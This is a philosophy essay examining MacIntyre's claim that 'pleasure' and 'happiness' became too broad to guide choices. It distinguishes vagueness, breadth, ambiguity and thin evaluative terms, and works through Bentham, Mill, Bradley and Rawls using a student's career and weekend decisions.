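# Can Vague Words Such as Happiness Guide a Choice Between Rival Objectives?

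## What it takes for a word to guide a choice

Happiness is one of the oldest answers to what a person should aim at. The Epicureans of ancient Greece gave a version of it, and the utilitarians of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries made happiness the test of right action and good law. Hardly anyone is against happiness, but critics complain that the word covers so much that "pursue happiness" doesn't help a person make a hard choice. Alasdair MacIntyre (1966) gave the complaint its best-known form in *A Short History of Ethics*, where he concluded that "pleasure" and "happiness" had become useless for evaluation. To judge whether he was right, we need to know what makes a word useful in making a choice, and how it can fail.

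### Ana's week

Ana is 18 and has to choose between training as a nurse and training as a violinist. Either will change what she enjoys and wants. A few years on the wards would probably teach her to take satisfaction in dressing a wound well and in a patient sleeping through the night. If she went to a conservatoire instead, after a few years she would hear faults in recordings she now loves and badly want to get rid of the same faults in her own playing.

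She also has smaller things to decide that week. On Friday she has an interview at the nursing school, and two buses go there. On Saturday she could go to a concert or on a hike with friends, and she would like to do both.

These are choices at three different levels. With the buses, Ana is choosing a means to a fixed end, being at the interview on time. On Saturday she is choosing between things she already desires. With the training she is choosing which desires and dispositions to cultivate. A disposition is a settled tendency to want, enjoy or do certain things, and training can form or change it. MacIntyre's argument relies on the difference between the second and third choices. He holds that in evaluating, people choose between things they already desire, but also between "the cultivation of alternative dispositions and desires".

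Real decisions involve more than one level. Nursing is also a means to a salary, and going to enough Saturday concerts will shape a person's taste. The levels are therefore a way to sort questions more than events, and Ana can ask all three kinds of question about one decision.

A word guides a choice when it ranks the options, or rules some out, on grounds other than the chooser's existing preference between them. The advice "do whatever gets you what you want" guides Ana's choice on Friday. Her interview is at ten, and one bus arrives at 9.40 and the other at 10.10, so following the advice means taking the earlier bus, however she feels about buses. On Saturday the same advice doesn't help her choose. If she already leans towards the concert, it only repeats that preference, and if she is torn, it adds nothing. The choice of training is harder still, because each course would give her new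 wants along with some chance of satisfying them, and the advice provides no way to decide which set of wants should count.

By contrast, "Do what helps the sick" clearly favours nursing but doesn't help in choosing between a concert and a hike. A word can therefore guide choices at one level but not at another, so anyone who calls a word useless should say which choice it is useless for.

A word guides a choice, in this sense, if it favours one option over another, even if it favours the wrong one. An astrologer who told Ana that people born in September belong in hospitals would be guiding her choice, though badly. The complaint against "happiness" is that it favours no option, and so cannot guide a choice even badly. Whether happiness is the right thing to aim at is a separate question.

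### Four ways a word can fail

Philosophers use "vague" more narrowly than other people, who tend to apply it to any unhelpful word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vagueness*, a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. "Tall" is the usual example. A man of 1.8 metres is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and no measurement or reflection on the word's meaning will settle whether he is. The borderline region has no sharp edge either, since it is unclear whether some people are borderline cases.

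Still, "tall" has plenty of clear cases, and a vague word can guide a choice wherever the options fall among them. Lawyers have argued about this because statutes are full of vague words. Waldron (2011), in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action*, discusses a 1917 Ohio case about a law that required drivers to keep to a "reasonable speed". The objection to the law is that it gives drivers little guidance and leaves them unsure whether they are breaking it. Waldron replies that the standard guides drivers by requiring them to work out what the circumstances call for, whereas a rule would give them a number to obey. *How to Do Things with Standards* draws the same contrast between a speed limit and a duty to take reasonable care. This reply may not fully answer the objection for a driver who faces a fine over a borderline speed, but a driver doing ninety past a school gate knows what "reasonable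 speed" requires of her.

Breadth is a different defect. A term is broad for a given choice when it applies to so many things that it fails to separate the options. Most general words are harmless in this way, and they are often convenient. The encyclopedia's example is a girl who says she wants a toy rather than clothes, which narrows the range of gifts without naming one. Suppose her grandmother goes to a department store to buy the gift. Knowing that the girl wants a toy helps her choose between the clothing and toy departments, but it doesn't help her choose among the toys, because the word "toy", with the same meaning as before, now applies to every option.

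A word can be broad without being vague. "Prime number" has no borderline cases, but telling someone to pick a prime from 3, 7 and 11 does not help them choose, because all three are prime. Defining the term more precisely would not help, because its definition is already exact.

A word is ambiguous when it has several meanings. In the encyclopedia's example, a driver asks "Do I turn left?" and gets the answer "Right." Either meaning of the answer would guide him, but they would send him in opposite directions. He can resolve the ambiguity by asking the passenger which she meant. Vagueness cannot be removed this way. A speaker who says "child" can explain that she meant a young person and not somebody's offspring, but she cannot make the word literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it.

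The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats the vagueness of words as a form of ambiguity, in which one expression stands for many more precise ones. Even if so, the practical difference remains for someone making a choice. The driver needs to know which of two meanings the passenger had in mind, while someone faced with a borderline case has to decide where to draw the line because the word's meaning doesn't settle it.

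Finally, a word may be purely evaluative, like "good", which commends a thing without describing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* calls such words "thin". Someone who calls an action bad evaluates it negatively but commits herself to little about what it was like, whereas evaluative words that also describe, such as "courageous", commit her to more. If Ana asks her uncle which training to take and he says "the good one", he favors one option, or tries to, whereas a broad word would be true of both. But he mentions no feature by which Ana could tell which option he means.

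"Good" often does guide a choice, though. Hare (1952) argues in *Commending and Choosing* that to commend a thing is to make known a standard for judging things of its class, and so to guide someone's choice among them. If the uncle recommends the good bus, Ana knows roughly what he means, because people agree about what buses are for and so share a standard that includes punctuality and perhaps clean seats. People agree much less about careers, so Ana would learn less from hearing a career called good.

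A speaker in the Gifford Lectures, a lecture series at the Scottish universities, raised a difficulty for Hare. On Hare's account, an agent could always choose otherwise, and would then have adopted other reasons; the only constraint is that he be consistent. The speaker found something "distinctly odd" in the idea of choosing what is to count as a reason. If the objection is sound, "good" ranks nursing and music only after Ana has picked a standard, and nothing in the word limits which standard she picks. She could make nursing come out best or worst, provided that she judged other careers in the same way. That requirement is weak, though it would stop her from praising nursing for its steady income while treating income as irrelevant to music.

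### Which defect "happiness" has

"Happiness" has all four problems to some degree. It has borderline cases, such as a man with a tolerable job, a bad back and a good marriage, who may be neither clearly happy nor clearly not happy. It is ambiguous, since it can mean a passing feeling or the condition of a whole life. And people sometimes use it as little more than a term of praise, as when they refuse to call a contented fraudster "truly happy" and mean only that they disapprove of him.

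MacIntyre objects to happiness in a "broad, undifferentiated sense". This breadth differs from vagueness, since a word can have either defect without the other. Suppose "happiness" had no borderline cases, so that each state and activity definitely counted or definitely did not, but the word still covered everything people aim at. It would not help Ana choose between nursing and the violin, because both would clearly count. Now suppose "happiness" meant only a cheerful mood. The word would still be vague, because cheerfulness shades into calm, but it would favour whichever training was likely to bring her much more cheerfulness.

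People often frame the charge as one of vagueness, partly because "vague" has a second sense in ordinary English, "abnormally general". According to the encyclopedia's entry on vagueness, this second sense leads to a good deal of equivocation, even among people explaining what vagueness is. Lanius, in *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?*, reports a similar confusion in legal theory. The philosopher Roy Sorensen had argued that vagueness, once strictly separated from generality, has no function in law. Lanius disagrees, but grants that most arguments for the value of vagueness succeed only by confusing it with generality.

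Confusing vagueness with breadth is harmful in the case of happiness because it suggests the wrong remedy and the wrong reply. The remedy is to define the word more precisely, but a precisely defined word can still cover too much to guide a choice. The reply is that most useful words are vague, which is true but doesn't address the complaint that "happiness" covers too much.

A word like "happiness" might also drift towards breadth because the more specific a claim is, the less likely it is to be true. A single monk who likes being gloomy refutes "Everyone wants to be cheerful." "Everyone wants to be happy" becomes easier to defend the more "happy" covers, but once it covers even the monk's gloom, Ana can't use the claim to choose. A philosopher who wants happiness to be both what everybody seeks and what everybody should consult in choosing needs a broad meaning for the first and a specific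 one for the second.

### Bentham and Mill

The two philosophers MacIntyre mainly has in mind wanted something close to that. Jeremy Bentham, an English legal reformer, wrote the classic statement of utilitarianism, and John Stuart Mill revised it in the nineteenth century.

Both were hedonists in the philosophical sense, meaning they believed that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. On this view, money, knowledge and surgery may be worth having, but only for the pleasure they contain or bring about, or the pain they prevent.

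Hedonism is a claim about what is good, so Bentham and Mill each added a principle about what to do. In *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham defines the principle of utility as the one that approves or disapproves of every action, including those of governments, according to its tendency to increase or diminish the happiness of the party whose interest is in question. That party may be one person or a whole community, whose interest is the sum of its members' interests. Mill, in *Utilitarianism*, holds that actions are right in proportion as they tend to promote happiness and wrong as they tend to produce the reverse. By happiness he means "pleasure, and the absence of pain". His standard is the greatest total happiness, not the agent's own, so Ana would have to count her future patients and listeners as well as herself.

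*Mill's Utilitarianism*, an introductory essay in Mill's *Collected Works*, states his principle as saying that a person should do something if and only if it would cause more happiness than any alternative. If nursing would bring about a larger surplus of pleasure over pain than anything else Ana could do, she should become a nurse, even if she would rather play. This comparison has the form a guide to choice should have, because it gives her a reason that doesn't depend on which option she prefers. But it can guide her only if "happiness" refers to something that one option can contain more of than another.

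Bentham's text doesn't settle how broadly he means "pleasure". He explains utility as the tendency to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness", and remarks that in the present case all of these come to the same thing. He may mean that "good" and "benefit" refer only to pleasure, in which case his principle is definite, and anyone who values something else has a clear view to disagree with. Or he may be using "pleasure" to cover every kind of benefit, in which case nobody need disagree, but the principle doesn't help Ana. Mill concedes that a clear view of the standard requires saying much more about which things the ideas of pleasure and pain include, and "to what extent this is left an open question".

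Mill meant the principle to apply to choices like Ana's training as well as everyday ones. He says utilitarians believe that dispositions and actions are virtuous only because they promote some end other than virtue, and he thought utilitarianism could reach its goal only if people generally cultivated nobleness of character. He also saw that an occupation can change what a person is able to enjoy. The capacity for the nobler feelings, he writes, is "a very tender plant", and in most young people it soon dies if their work and company do not exercise it. Suppose that Ana takes up nursing, has no time for the violin, and after ten years does not miss it. On Mill's account, this would be poor evidence that she chose well, because she might by then have lost the ability to enjoy the violin.

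## MacIntyre's argument that "pleasure" and "happiness" have degenerated

MacIntyre's attack on the two words takes up about a page of *A Short History of Ethics*, in chapter 17, which deals with the reformers, utilitarians and idealists of the nineteenth century. He has just described how Mill tried to bring every object of human desire under the one concept of pleasure. Mill could attempt this, MacIntyre thinks, because the concept had already begun to degenerate. The passage runs several claims together, and they are easier to judge separately:

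1. "Pleasure" once named one kind of goal among others. Hedonists and puritans stretched it, and "happiness" with it, until the words named any goal at all.
2. In this stretched sense, "Pursue happiness!" means only "Try to achieve what you desire."
3. Evaluation involves more than choosing between things we already desire. People also choose which desires and dispositions to cultivate.
4. Where objects of desire compete, or where desires themselves compete, the instruction to try to achieve what you desire is "silent and empty".

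MacIntyre therefore concludes that the words are useless for evaluation. He adds that this holds whether the happiness pursued is one's own or that of the greatest number.

MacIntyre illustrates the first claim with a short story. Hedonists began by recommending pleasure over other goals. Then they became defensive and insisted that they meant not only wine, women and song but also higher pleasures such as reading Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*. The puritans insisted that they opposed only low or false pleasures and were all for the lasting joys of the godly. Both parties therefore had a motive to widen the meaning of "pleasure".

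MacIntyre thinks "duty" degenerated in the same way, as he explains at more length earlier in the book. A policeman's duties can be listed, and in a society that thinks about morality entirely in terms of roles, so can a father's or a king's. Once people detach "duty" from roles but keep the word, they have to ask what a man's duty is simply as a man, and the answer becomes vague. MacIntyre finds this change partly complete in Jane Austen. In *Mansfield Park*, Mary Crawford's criticism can force Edmund Bertram to ask whether becoming a clergyman will make him more or less of a man. Austen's naval officers don't have this problem, because their profession still defines their duty.

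The parallel is imperfect because "duty" lost its connection with a list of tasks, and "pleasure" never had such a list. On MacIntyre's account, people contrasted pleasure with other goals, such as honour or salvation. So his history is true if people once used "pleasure" for one goal as opposed to others, and later stopped.

### Whether the history is true

MacIntyre cites no texts for his story about the hedonists and puritans, and he may not have meant it as ordinary history. In the chapter that discusses "duty", he describes his method as tracing an "ideal historical sequence", a simplified pattern that helps a reader notice similar changes elsewhere. His preface to the 1998 edition discusses four chapters that needed particular correction. Chapter 17 isn't one of them, but he doesn't claim the list is complete.

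The beginning of MacIntyre's story looks wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pleasure*, people have used "pleasure" and its equivalents inclusively from ancient Greece to the present, in ordinary speech and song as well as in philosophy. In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle even suggests that the word narrowed. He says bodily pleasures took over the name because people pursue them most often and everybody shares them. "Happiness" fits the story even less well. The main entry, *Pleasure* (2005), observes that people now often use "happiness" for feeling good, whereas older uses signified good fortune or success in life as a whole. If so, the word has become more specific, at least in that use.

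This evidence doesn't bear on the end of MacIntyre's story, though. The encyclopedia's inclusive sense covers joy, gladness, liking and enjoyment, which are all ways of feeling good, but it doesn't cover everything that people aim at. A man who wants his debts paid after his death isn't aiming at a feeling, since he expects to have none by then. MacIntyre's broad sense would count the payment as part of the man's pleasure, but the inclusive sense would not.

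One sense of "pleasure" comes closer to what MacIntyre describes, but it has a different origin. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick points out in *Methods of Ethics* that when we say a man does something "at his pleasure" or "as he pleases", we usually mean only that he chose to do it, whether or not he was seeking a feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same use in the word's Latin ancestors, where the *placita* of Roman law were things the parties or authorities had agreed to, even if they were not glad about it. This use is old and did not arise from hedonists' embarrassment. A philosopher who confuses "what he pleases" with "what gives him pleasure" will arrive at MacIntyre's broad sense without either meaning having degenerated.

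MacIntyre's conclusion doesn't depend on the history. The second claim is about what "Pursue happiness!" means in the broad sense, and it would be equally true however that sense arose. In his chapter on Aristotle, he makes a similar point without appealing to history. Pleasure comes from many kinds of activity, he says, so making it the goal of life would never by itself give anyone a reason to choose one kind over another.

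The history does help to explain why people would keep giving useless advice. MacIntyre argues similarly about "good". Some philosophers think that calling a thing good only announces the speaker's preference and adds a little prestige to it. MacIntyre thinks this prestige must be left over from a time when people applied the word by impersonal standards. "Happiness" might likewise sound like guidance because it used to be guidance. That would explain why people might mistake the word for guidance now, but it wouldn't show that they do.

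### Whether Bentham and Mill used the broad sense

MacIntyre says that Bentham and Mill both gave happiness its broad, undifferentiated sense. But in the same chapter he says that Bentham, who collected fifty-eight synonyms for pleasure, behaved as if happiness, enjoyment and pleasure all named one sensation that varies in intensity and duration. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because a single sensation is a very definite goal. MacIntyre also quotes the remark that, if the quantity of pleasure is equal, pushpin (a children's game) is as good as poetry. That remark would have no point if "pleasure" just meant whatever a person aims at. In his 1872 essay *Pleasure and Desire*, Sidgwick took Bentham to have the same definite end as Epicurus, which was as much pleasure as possible after subtracting the pains.

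Bentham's theory of motivation can make sense of MacIntyre's two descriptions. Bentham thought that the prospect of pleasure or relief from pain draws people to everything they aim at. On this theory pleasure has a part in every goal, but "pleasure" still doesn't mean "goal". If every dish on a menu contained salt, "salty" would apply to all of them, but it wouldn't mean "on the menu", and a diner could still ask which dish had the most salt. In the same way, Ana could ask which training would bring her more of Bentham's sensation. He may be wrong that any such sensation exists, but a false theory, like the astrologer's, can still rank the options. The charge of emptiness does apply where Bentham drops the theory and uses "pleasure" to mean benefit or good of any kind.

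Mill is a harder case. Officially he too means something definite, and *Mill's Utilitarianism* distinguishes his principle from the view that we should do whatever best fulfils human wants. The two views could recommend the same actions and still disagree about why those actions are right. MacIntyre's second claim treats the two views as the same. Mill's doctrine of higher pleasures, on which it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, gives MacIntyre better evidence. Someone who prefers the dissatisfied life, and still says that pleasure is his only standard, does seem to be using the word for whatever he values.

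The broad sense fits some of their contemporaries better. Sidgwick reports that Alexander Bain, a Scottish psychologist, identified pleasure and pain with the power to move people to act. On that definition, "pursue pleasure" means little more than "be moved by what moves you". Herbert Spencer's definition is less open to this objection, because he called pleasure a feeling that we try to bring into consciousness and keep there, which rules out the man with the debts.

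Ordinary speakers don't seem to use the broad sense much either, and MacIntyre himself provides some of the evidence. In *Pleasure as a Reason for Action*, published a year before the *Short History*, MacIntyre (1965) wrote that he could list a dozen things that would give him pleasure at that moment. He had the time and the money, and no strong reason to abstain, yet he wasn't rushing to open a Guinness or a new novel. "Pleasure" here can't mean whatever a person is aiming at, because he could have had these pleasures and wasn't aiming at them. *Pleasure and Happiness*, a paper in the journal *Philosophy*, makes a related observation about "happy". It would normally be absurd to call a man happy when he denies it, but just as absurd to accept that he is happy merely because he says so. So there are standards for applying the word, and he can fall short of them.

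So the degeneration, if there was one, affected some philosophers' use of the words more than everyone else's. MacIntyre could accept this, since his target is utilitarian theory. But he could no longer say that the words themselves have become useless.

### Rival objects and rival desires

Few people would dispute the third claim, and Mill himself accepted it. People even desire things they know are bad for them. Sidgwick gives the example of a man who wants champagne that is sure to disagree with him. He uses it to object to Hobbes, who held that each man calls "good" whatever he desires. Hobbes's view made "good" as broad as MacIntyre thinks "happiness" later became.

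Even if people choose new desires only by consulting old ones, the advice "Pursue happiness!" doesn't help them choose. Ana, for instance, may choose nursing because she already wants to be useful. She is then relying on that desire, and she learns nothing from the advice.

The fourth claim covers two kinds of conflict and is much less convincing about the first. The advice seemed useless for Ana's Saturday because she wanted both the concert and the hike. But desires differ in strength and are connected. A natural reading of the advice is that she should satisfy as much of what she desires as she can, giving stronger desires more weight. Suppose the orchestra repeats the concert on Sunday, while her friends can hike only on Saturday. On this reading, she should hike on Saturday and hear the concert on Sunday, even if she wants the concert more.

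Or suppose that the concert isn't repeated. On a rough scale of ten, her desire to hear it has a strength of 5. The hike would satisfy her desires for company and fresh air, each with a strength of 3. She leans towards the concert because it would satisfy her strongest single desire, but the hike has the higher total, 6 to 5. The numbers are artificial, and perhaps nobody can measure desires this way, but people do something similar when they remind a friend what else she wanted from the weekend. The advice then gives her a reason for choosing that doesn't just repeat her first inclination.

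It doesn't always work, because Ana may have already taken everything into account. So when objects of desire compete, the advice is better described as incomplete than as empty.

MacIntyre is also too quick to say that the greatest-number version does no better. Suppose Ana wants to practise the violin at five in the morning and forty neighbours want to sleep. "Try to achieve what you desire" permits her to practise, whereas "Try to achieve what people desire" requires her to wait until nine. So even in the broad sense, the utilitarian instruction can rank two options on grounds other than the chooser's preference, because it makes her count other people's desires.

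MacIntyre's argument about rival desires is stronger. The strengths of Ana's present desires can help her choose an outing for Saturday because she has those desires whichever outing she chooses. But her training will partly determine what she desires and how strongly. If "Try to achieve what you desire" refers to what she wants now, it leaves out most of what is at stake in choosing her training.

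A defender could take "what she desires" to mean whatever she will come to want. The advice would then be to acquire the desires she has the best chance of satisfying. That would probably favour nursing, since hospitals hire far more people than orchestras do. But this is a new principle. It doesn't follow from the advice to pursue happiness in the sense of achieving what she desires, and it is disputable because it recommends wanting whatever is easiest to get.

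### Mill's proof

MacIntyre uses the same ambiguity against Mill's argument for utilitarianism, known as Mill's proof. Mill grants that nobody can strictly prove a claim about ultimate ends, but he thinks some considerations should persuade a reasonable person. He says that just as the only way to show that a thing is visible is to show that people see it, the only way to show that a thing is desirable is to show that people desire it. Since everyone desires pleasure, he concludes that pleasure is desirable. To show that nothing else is desirable in itself, he argues that people first desired the apparent exceptions for the pleasure that went with them, and only later for their own sake.

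The usual objection to Mill's argument, which goes back to the philosopher G. E. Moore, is that people can desire what they ought not to, so what they do desire doesn't show what they should desire. MacIntyre thinks this misreads Mill, who had said he wasn't offering a strict proof. He reads Mill as appealing to what his opponent already accepts. If someone denies that pleasure is desirable, Mill can ask, "But don't you desire it?", knowing that the answer must be yes.

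Mill's argument works only if "all men desire pleasure" is a true statement of fact, and MacIntyre argues that it can't be. If "pleasure" means whatever people desire, the statement is a tautology, and an opponent can accept it without giving anything up. If "pleasure" means wine, women and song, the statement is false, because puritans don't desire those things and even people who do desire them want other things as well. Sidgwick had already stated the first half of this dilemma when he wrote that it is tautological to say we desire what is pleasant if "pleasant" means no more than "influences choice".

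The second half is a little hasty. A puritan who turns down a drink may want it badly, and that may be why he has to be so strict. But Mill's better reply is to reject both definitions. Shaver (2016), in *Sidgwick on Pleasure*, attributes to Sidgwick the view that pleasures are feelings that appear desirable simply as feelings, apart from what causes them and what they lead to. This covers the glow of a drink, the satisfaction of following a difficult proof and the puritan's joy in prayer, so it is much wider than wine, women and song. But it doesn't cover everything people aim at, since it leaves out the payment of the dead man's debts. On this definition, "everyone desires pleasure" could be false, but it is probably true. Even the puritan desires pleasure, since he looks forward to the joys of heaven.

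*Hedonism*, the chapter in which Moore examined Mill, states the principle at issue as the claim that pleasure is the only thing we ought to aim at. To support that principle, Mill must also show that people desire nothing else for its own sake, and the middle definition helps him less here. MacIntyre points out that Mill's treatment of the exceptions counts against this claim, because if people come to want something else for its own sake, they have a goal other than pleasure, however they acquired it.

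The speaker in the Gifford Lectures suggests why it has seemed so plausible that people desire only pleasure. Besides the pleasures of the senses and of an active life, he says, there is the pleasure of satisfaction, which people feel when they get what they wanted, even if the thing itself gives them no pleasure. Because this feeling usually follows success, people easily mistake it for their aim. But if Ana is pleased to pass her nursing exams, it is because she wanted to pass them. If she had wanted only the feeling, she would have had nothing to feel satisfied about.

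*Pleasure and Desire* (2025), a philosophy blog post with the same title as Sidgwick's essay, offers Mill some modern support. It argues on scientific grounds that to desire something is to represent it as pleasurable. When a person imagines doing something, the parts of the brain that assign value respond with some degree of pleasure or displeasure, and this response becomes part of how she represents the outcome. Experiments could count against this claim, so it isn't a tautology. But it doesn't fully support Mill's position. If the thought of a glass of wine attracts someone because the thought is pleasant, she may still want the wine itself. The theory describes how people represent the things they desire, and it allows that they desire many different things.

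Mill could retreat further and say that people aim at pleasure unconsciously. Sidgwick thought this difficult to disprove, because some pleasure normally accompanies success and there is no clear way to find out what people are unconsciously aiming at. But a claim that no evidence could count against won't persuade an opponent who sincerely reports wanting something else. Mill's own answer was that the things people come to desire for their own sake become parts of their happiness. This may be right, but he would have to explain how happiness can have parts without becoming another name for everything people want.

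So the proof does fail, because its claim that people desire nothing but pleasure is unsupported. MacIntyre instead blames the vagueness of the word "pleasure", but the middle definition makes the word clear enough.

### The ten sadists

MacIntyre calls the instruction to pursue happiness empty, and two pages later he argues that the greatest-happiness principle could justify terrible things. He imagines a society of twelve people, ten of them sadists who would get great pleasure from torturing the other two, and asks whether the principle requires the torture. In an earlier chapter he asks whether the pleasure that medieval Christians or modern Germans got from persecuting Jews might have outweighed the Jews' pain and so justified the persecution. MacIntyre knows that Bentham and Mill would have been horrified. He takes this to show that they rely on other moral standards, which they build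 into their definition of the greatest happiness without acknowledging it.

An empty principle couldn't require anybody to be tortured. The example works only if pleasure comes in amounts that can be added up. Suppose each of ten sadists would gain 10 units and each of two victims would lose 40. The gains come to 100 and the losses to 80, so the principle requires the torture. If each victim would lose 60, the losses come to 120, and the principle forbids it. We may find it monstrous that the answer should depend on such a sum, but a principle that requires torture in one case and forbids it in the other isn't empty.

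MacIntyre's text suggests that an empty word takes whatever content its user supplies. He says that the concept of happiness is "so amorphous and so adaptable" that it attracts people who want a court of appeal certain to rule in their favour. *MacIntyre on Morality* reports that in *After Virtue* he called the greatest happiness a pseudo-concept. A government that wants to deport a minority can claim that the happiness of the people requires it. Since the word rules nothing out, nobody can use it to show that the government is wrong.

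An empty word can therefore be dangerous, especially if people also believe that the general happiness overrides every other principle. MacIntyre discusses a case from the philosopher E. F. Carritt, in which hanging an innocent man would deter murderers because the public believes him guilty. A tough-minded utilitarian might accept the hanging. MacIntyre worries that someone who lets utility override the rule against hanging the innocent, with no fixed idea of what utility is, has removed a barrier to doing almost anything.

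It doesn't explain the example of the sadists, however, because nobody supplies the content there. The principle requires the torture because of what pleasure is and how much of it there would be. If a kind-hearted utilitarian could escape that result by deciding to mean something nicer by "pleasure", the principle wouldn't require the torture. Although people can use an empty word to excuse an atrocity, the word must have some content for the principle to require one.

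MacIntyre therefore has two objections, each to a different kind of utilitarian. A utilitarian who uses "happiness" for whatever people aim at, with no measure attached, can't condemn any atrocity on that basis, while one who uses it for a measurable quantity may have to endorse an atrocity. The objections are consistent, and together they make a respectable dilemma. But MacIntyre doesn't separate them, and a reader who has accepted that the word is empty has no reason to fear that pursuing happiness would require an atrocity.

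### Bradley's earlier charge

The Oxford idealist F. H. Bradley had complained that the formula has no content ninety years before MacIntyre did. Bradley's *Ethical Studies*, first published in 1876, attacked both the utilitarians, who made pleasure the end, and Kant, who made it duty for duty's sake. As MacIntyre summarises him, Bradley thought that both had made the same mistake. People in different circumstances pursue very different ends, and each theory tries to bring them all under one description. A description that covers everything a man might pursue is too general to identify anything he must pursue.

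Bradley's argument is close to MacIntyre's, and it also pairs pleasure with duty. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on what the words used to mean. Bradley thinks the trouble comes from wanting one formula to cover every end, so it would have arisen even if nobody had ever stretched a word's meaning. But his argument has the same weakness as MacIntyre's. A description that applies to every end can still distinguish between them if it applies to some more than others, as with the salty dishes, and Bentham thought that pleasure was like this.

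Kant had another formula, which forbids treating people merely as means. It would rule out torturing the two victims, so it has content. In the 1998 preface, MacIntyre regretted leaving it out of his book.

Bradley's second argument against pleasure is that it comes on top of an end someone already desires, so it can't itself be the end. This looks right about Ana's exams but not about everything, since a person can get into a hot bath just for the feeling.

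Bradley's own proposal was that each person should find his station in life and carry out its duties. These duties are more specific than "Pursue happiness!" A ward sister knows what she has to do by six o'clock, and she can't change it by wanting something else. But Bradley allowed that people have some choice of station, and said that their duties are fixed once they have chosen. Ana hasn't yet chosen between nursing and the violin, and "do the duties of your station" applies equally to both. Since it gives her specific duties only after she chooses, Bradley's formula is as little help to her as the one he was attacking.

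MacIntyre's argument, if sound, applies to only one sense of "happiness". If the word means whatever people aim at, and pursuing happiness means trying to achieve what one already desires, then the word can't help anyone choose which desires to acquire, and it gives only limited help with the desires they already have. The argument leaves open whether the word can guide a choice in its other senses. The most definite of these is Bentham's, in which happiness is a feeling that one life may contain more of than another.

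## Pleasure as a definite feeling

If pleasure is a single sensation, as Bentham seems to have thought, one afternoon can contain more of it than another, and "Seek pleasure" favours the afternoon with more. *Utilitarian Ethics* observes that utilitarians have generally created problems for themselves by treating happiness as a sum of pleasures. The problems concern whether anyone can calculate the sum and whether anyone should act on the result.

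### Adding up two Saturdays

According to *A Short History of Ethics*, Bentham compared pleasures by how intense they are, how long they last, how certain they are, and how soon they will come. Ana can try this on her choice between the concert and the hike. The numbers below are invented. Each hour counts for as many units as its intensity, and zero stands for an hour that feels neither good nor bad.

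| Saturday | Pleasure | Pain | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | 2 hours at 7 = 14 | none | 14 |
| Hike | 5 hours at 4 = 20 | 2 hours with a blister at 2 = 4 | 16 |

The hike scores higher, by 16 to 14, even though Ana leans towards the concert, so the sum doesn't just reflect her preference. Certainty can change the result. If there is a one in four chance of rain, and a wet hike would be worth only 4, the hike is worth 13 on average (three quarters of 16, plus a quarter of 4), and the concert scores higher. Nearness makes no difference because both outings are on the same day.

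People tend to find such sums ridiculous. The Great Ideas (2022) quotes Henry Hazlitt, who says that we may prefer the symphony to bridge but can't meaningfully prefer it "3.72 times as much". The Great Ideas concedes that nobody can quantify pleasure the way we quantify cheese, but rejects the conclusion that pleasures don't add up at all, since a thousand employees who hear of a pay rise surely have more pleasure between them than one of them has.

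Ana doesn't need Hazlitt's decimals anyway. The hike comes to 16 and the concert lasts two hours, so on a dry day the concert wins only if its intensity is above 8, twice that of the walking. She therefore has to judge whether an hour of the music would be more than twice as pleasant as an hour on the hill. She may not be sure, but the question isn't absurd. She does need more than a ranking, because if she knew only that the music was the more intense pleasure, she couldn't tell whether two hours of it outweighed five hours of walking.

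In principle, the same method extends to Ana's training, where MacIntyre thought the word "happiness" most useless. "Try to achieve what you desire" fails there because each course would change her desires. The amount of a sensation doesn't depend in the same way on which desires she has. Ten years of nursing and ten years of playing would each contain some amount of it. Ana can't find out these amounts in advance, but she would at least be guessing at a fact. So a narrow definition restores guidance, provided that the sensation exists, but it doesn't establish whether she should want as much of it as possible.

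### Rawls's objection

In *A Theory of Justice*, the American political philosopher John Rawls (1999) rejects hedonism as a method of choice and tries to explain why anyone would be driven to it. He imagines a hedonist who believes that a rational person needs one supreme aim (a "dominant end") against which to weigh all the others. Happiness can't be that aim, because Rawls holds that a person is happy when a rational plan of life is going well, and she must choose the plan first. Power or wealth could be, but it would be fanatical to sacrifice everything else to either. The hedonist therefore settles on agreeable feeling. People get it from smelling roses, tasting chocolate and having their affection returned, so aiming at it doesn't tie anyone to a particular pursuit.

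Rawls replies that once pleasure is definite enough for its intensity and duration to enter into a calculation, it is no longer plausible as the sole rational aim. Preferring one attribute of sensation to everything else is as unbalanced as preferring power to everything else. This is easy to overlook because many different things produce the feeling. A hedonist who has friends, plays the cello and works in a hospital may seem to have several interests, but he values each of them only for the feeling and would give up any of them for something that produced more of it.

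Rawls's objection is almost the reverse of MacIntyre's. MacIntyre says that "pleasure" covers too much to favour any option, while Rawls accepts that the narrow sense favours some options but denies that a sensible person would always choose them. If both are right, hedonists can make their principle usable only by narrowing "pleasure", and nobody should use the principle that results.

Hedonists can reply that Rawls relies heavily on an imperfect comparison with power. Power seems worthless to a person who will never feel or do anything with it, whereas an agreeable feeling seems to be worth something to the person who has it, even if it leads to nothing. This difference makes the hedonist's choice of aim less arbitrary than the miser's, though it doesn't show that feeling is the only thing worth having. The objection also applies only to people who make pleasure their sole aim. Ana could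 use Bentham's sum for her Saturdays, when little else is at stake, and ignore it when a friend is in trouble. She would then have a usable measure of pleasure without being a hedonist.

### Intensity, duration and pain

Rawls has another objection, which does threaten the sum's ability to guide a choice. Intensity, duration and pain are different quantities, so somebody has to decide how much of one is worth how much of another. Rawls cites Aristotle's good man, who will lay down his life for his friends if necessary, because he prefers a short period of intense pleasure to a long one of mild enjoyment. He also cites Petrarch, who said that a thousand pleasures are not worth one pain. Petrarch must be using a standard more basic than either pleasure or pain, and Rawls thinks each person has to settle on such a standard by considering the full range of her inclinations and desires.

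Ana's table already contains decisions of this kind. Multiplying intensity by hours assumes that an hour at 8 is worth two hours at 4, and subtracting the blister assumes that a unit of pain cancels exactly one unit of pleasure. Changing either assumption can put the concert ahead of the hike, even if her predictions of how everything will feel stay the same. If she has a little of Petrarch's temperament and counts pain double, the hike falls to 12, below the concert. If she sides with Aristotle's good man and treats an hour at 7 as worth 9, the concert rises to 18, above the hike.

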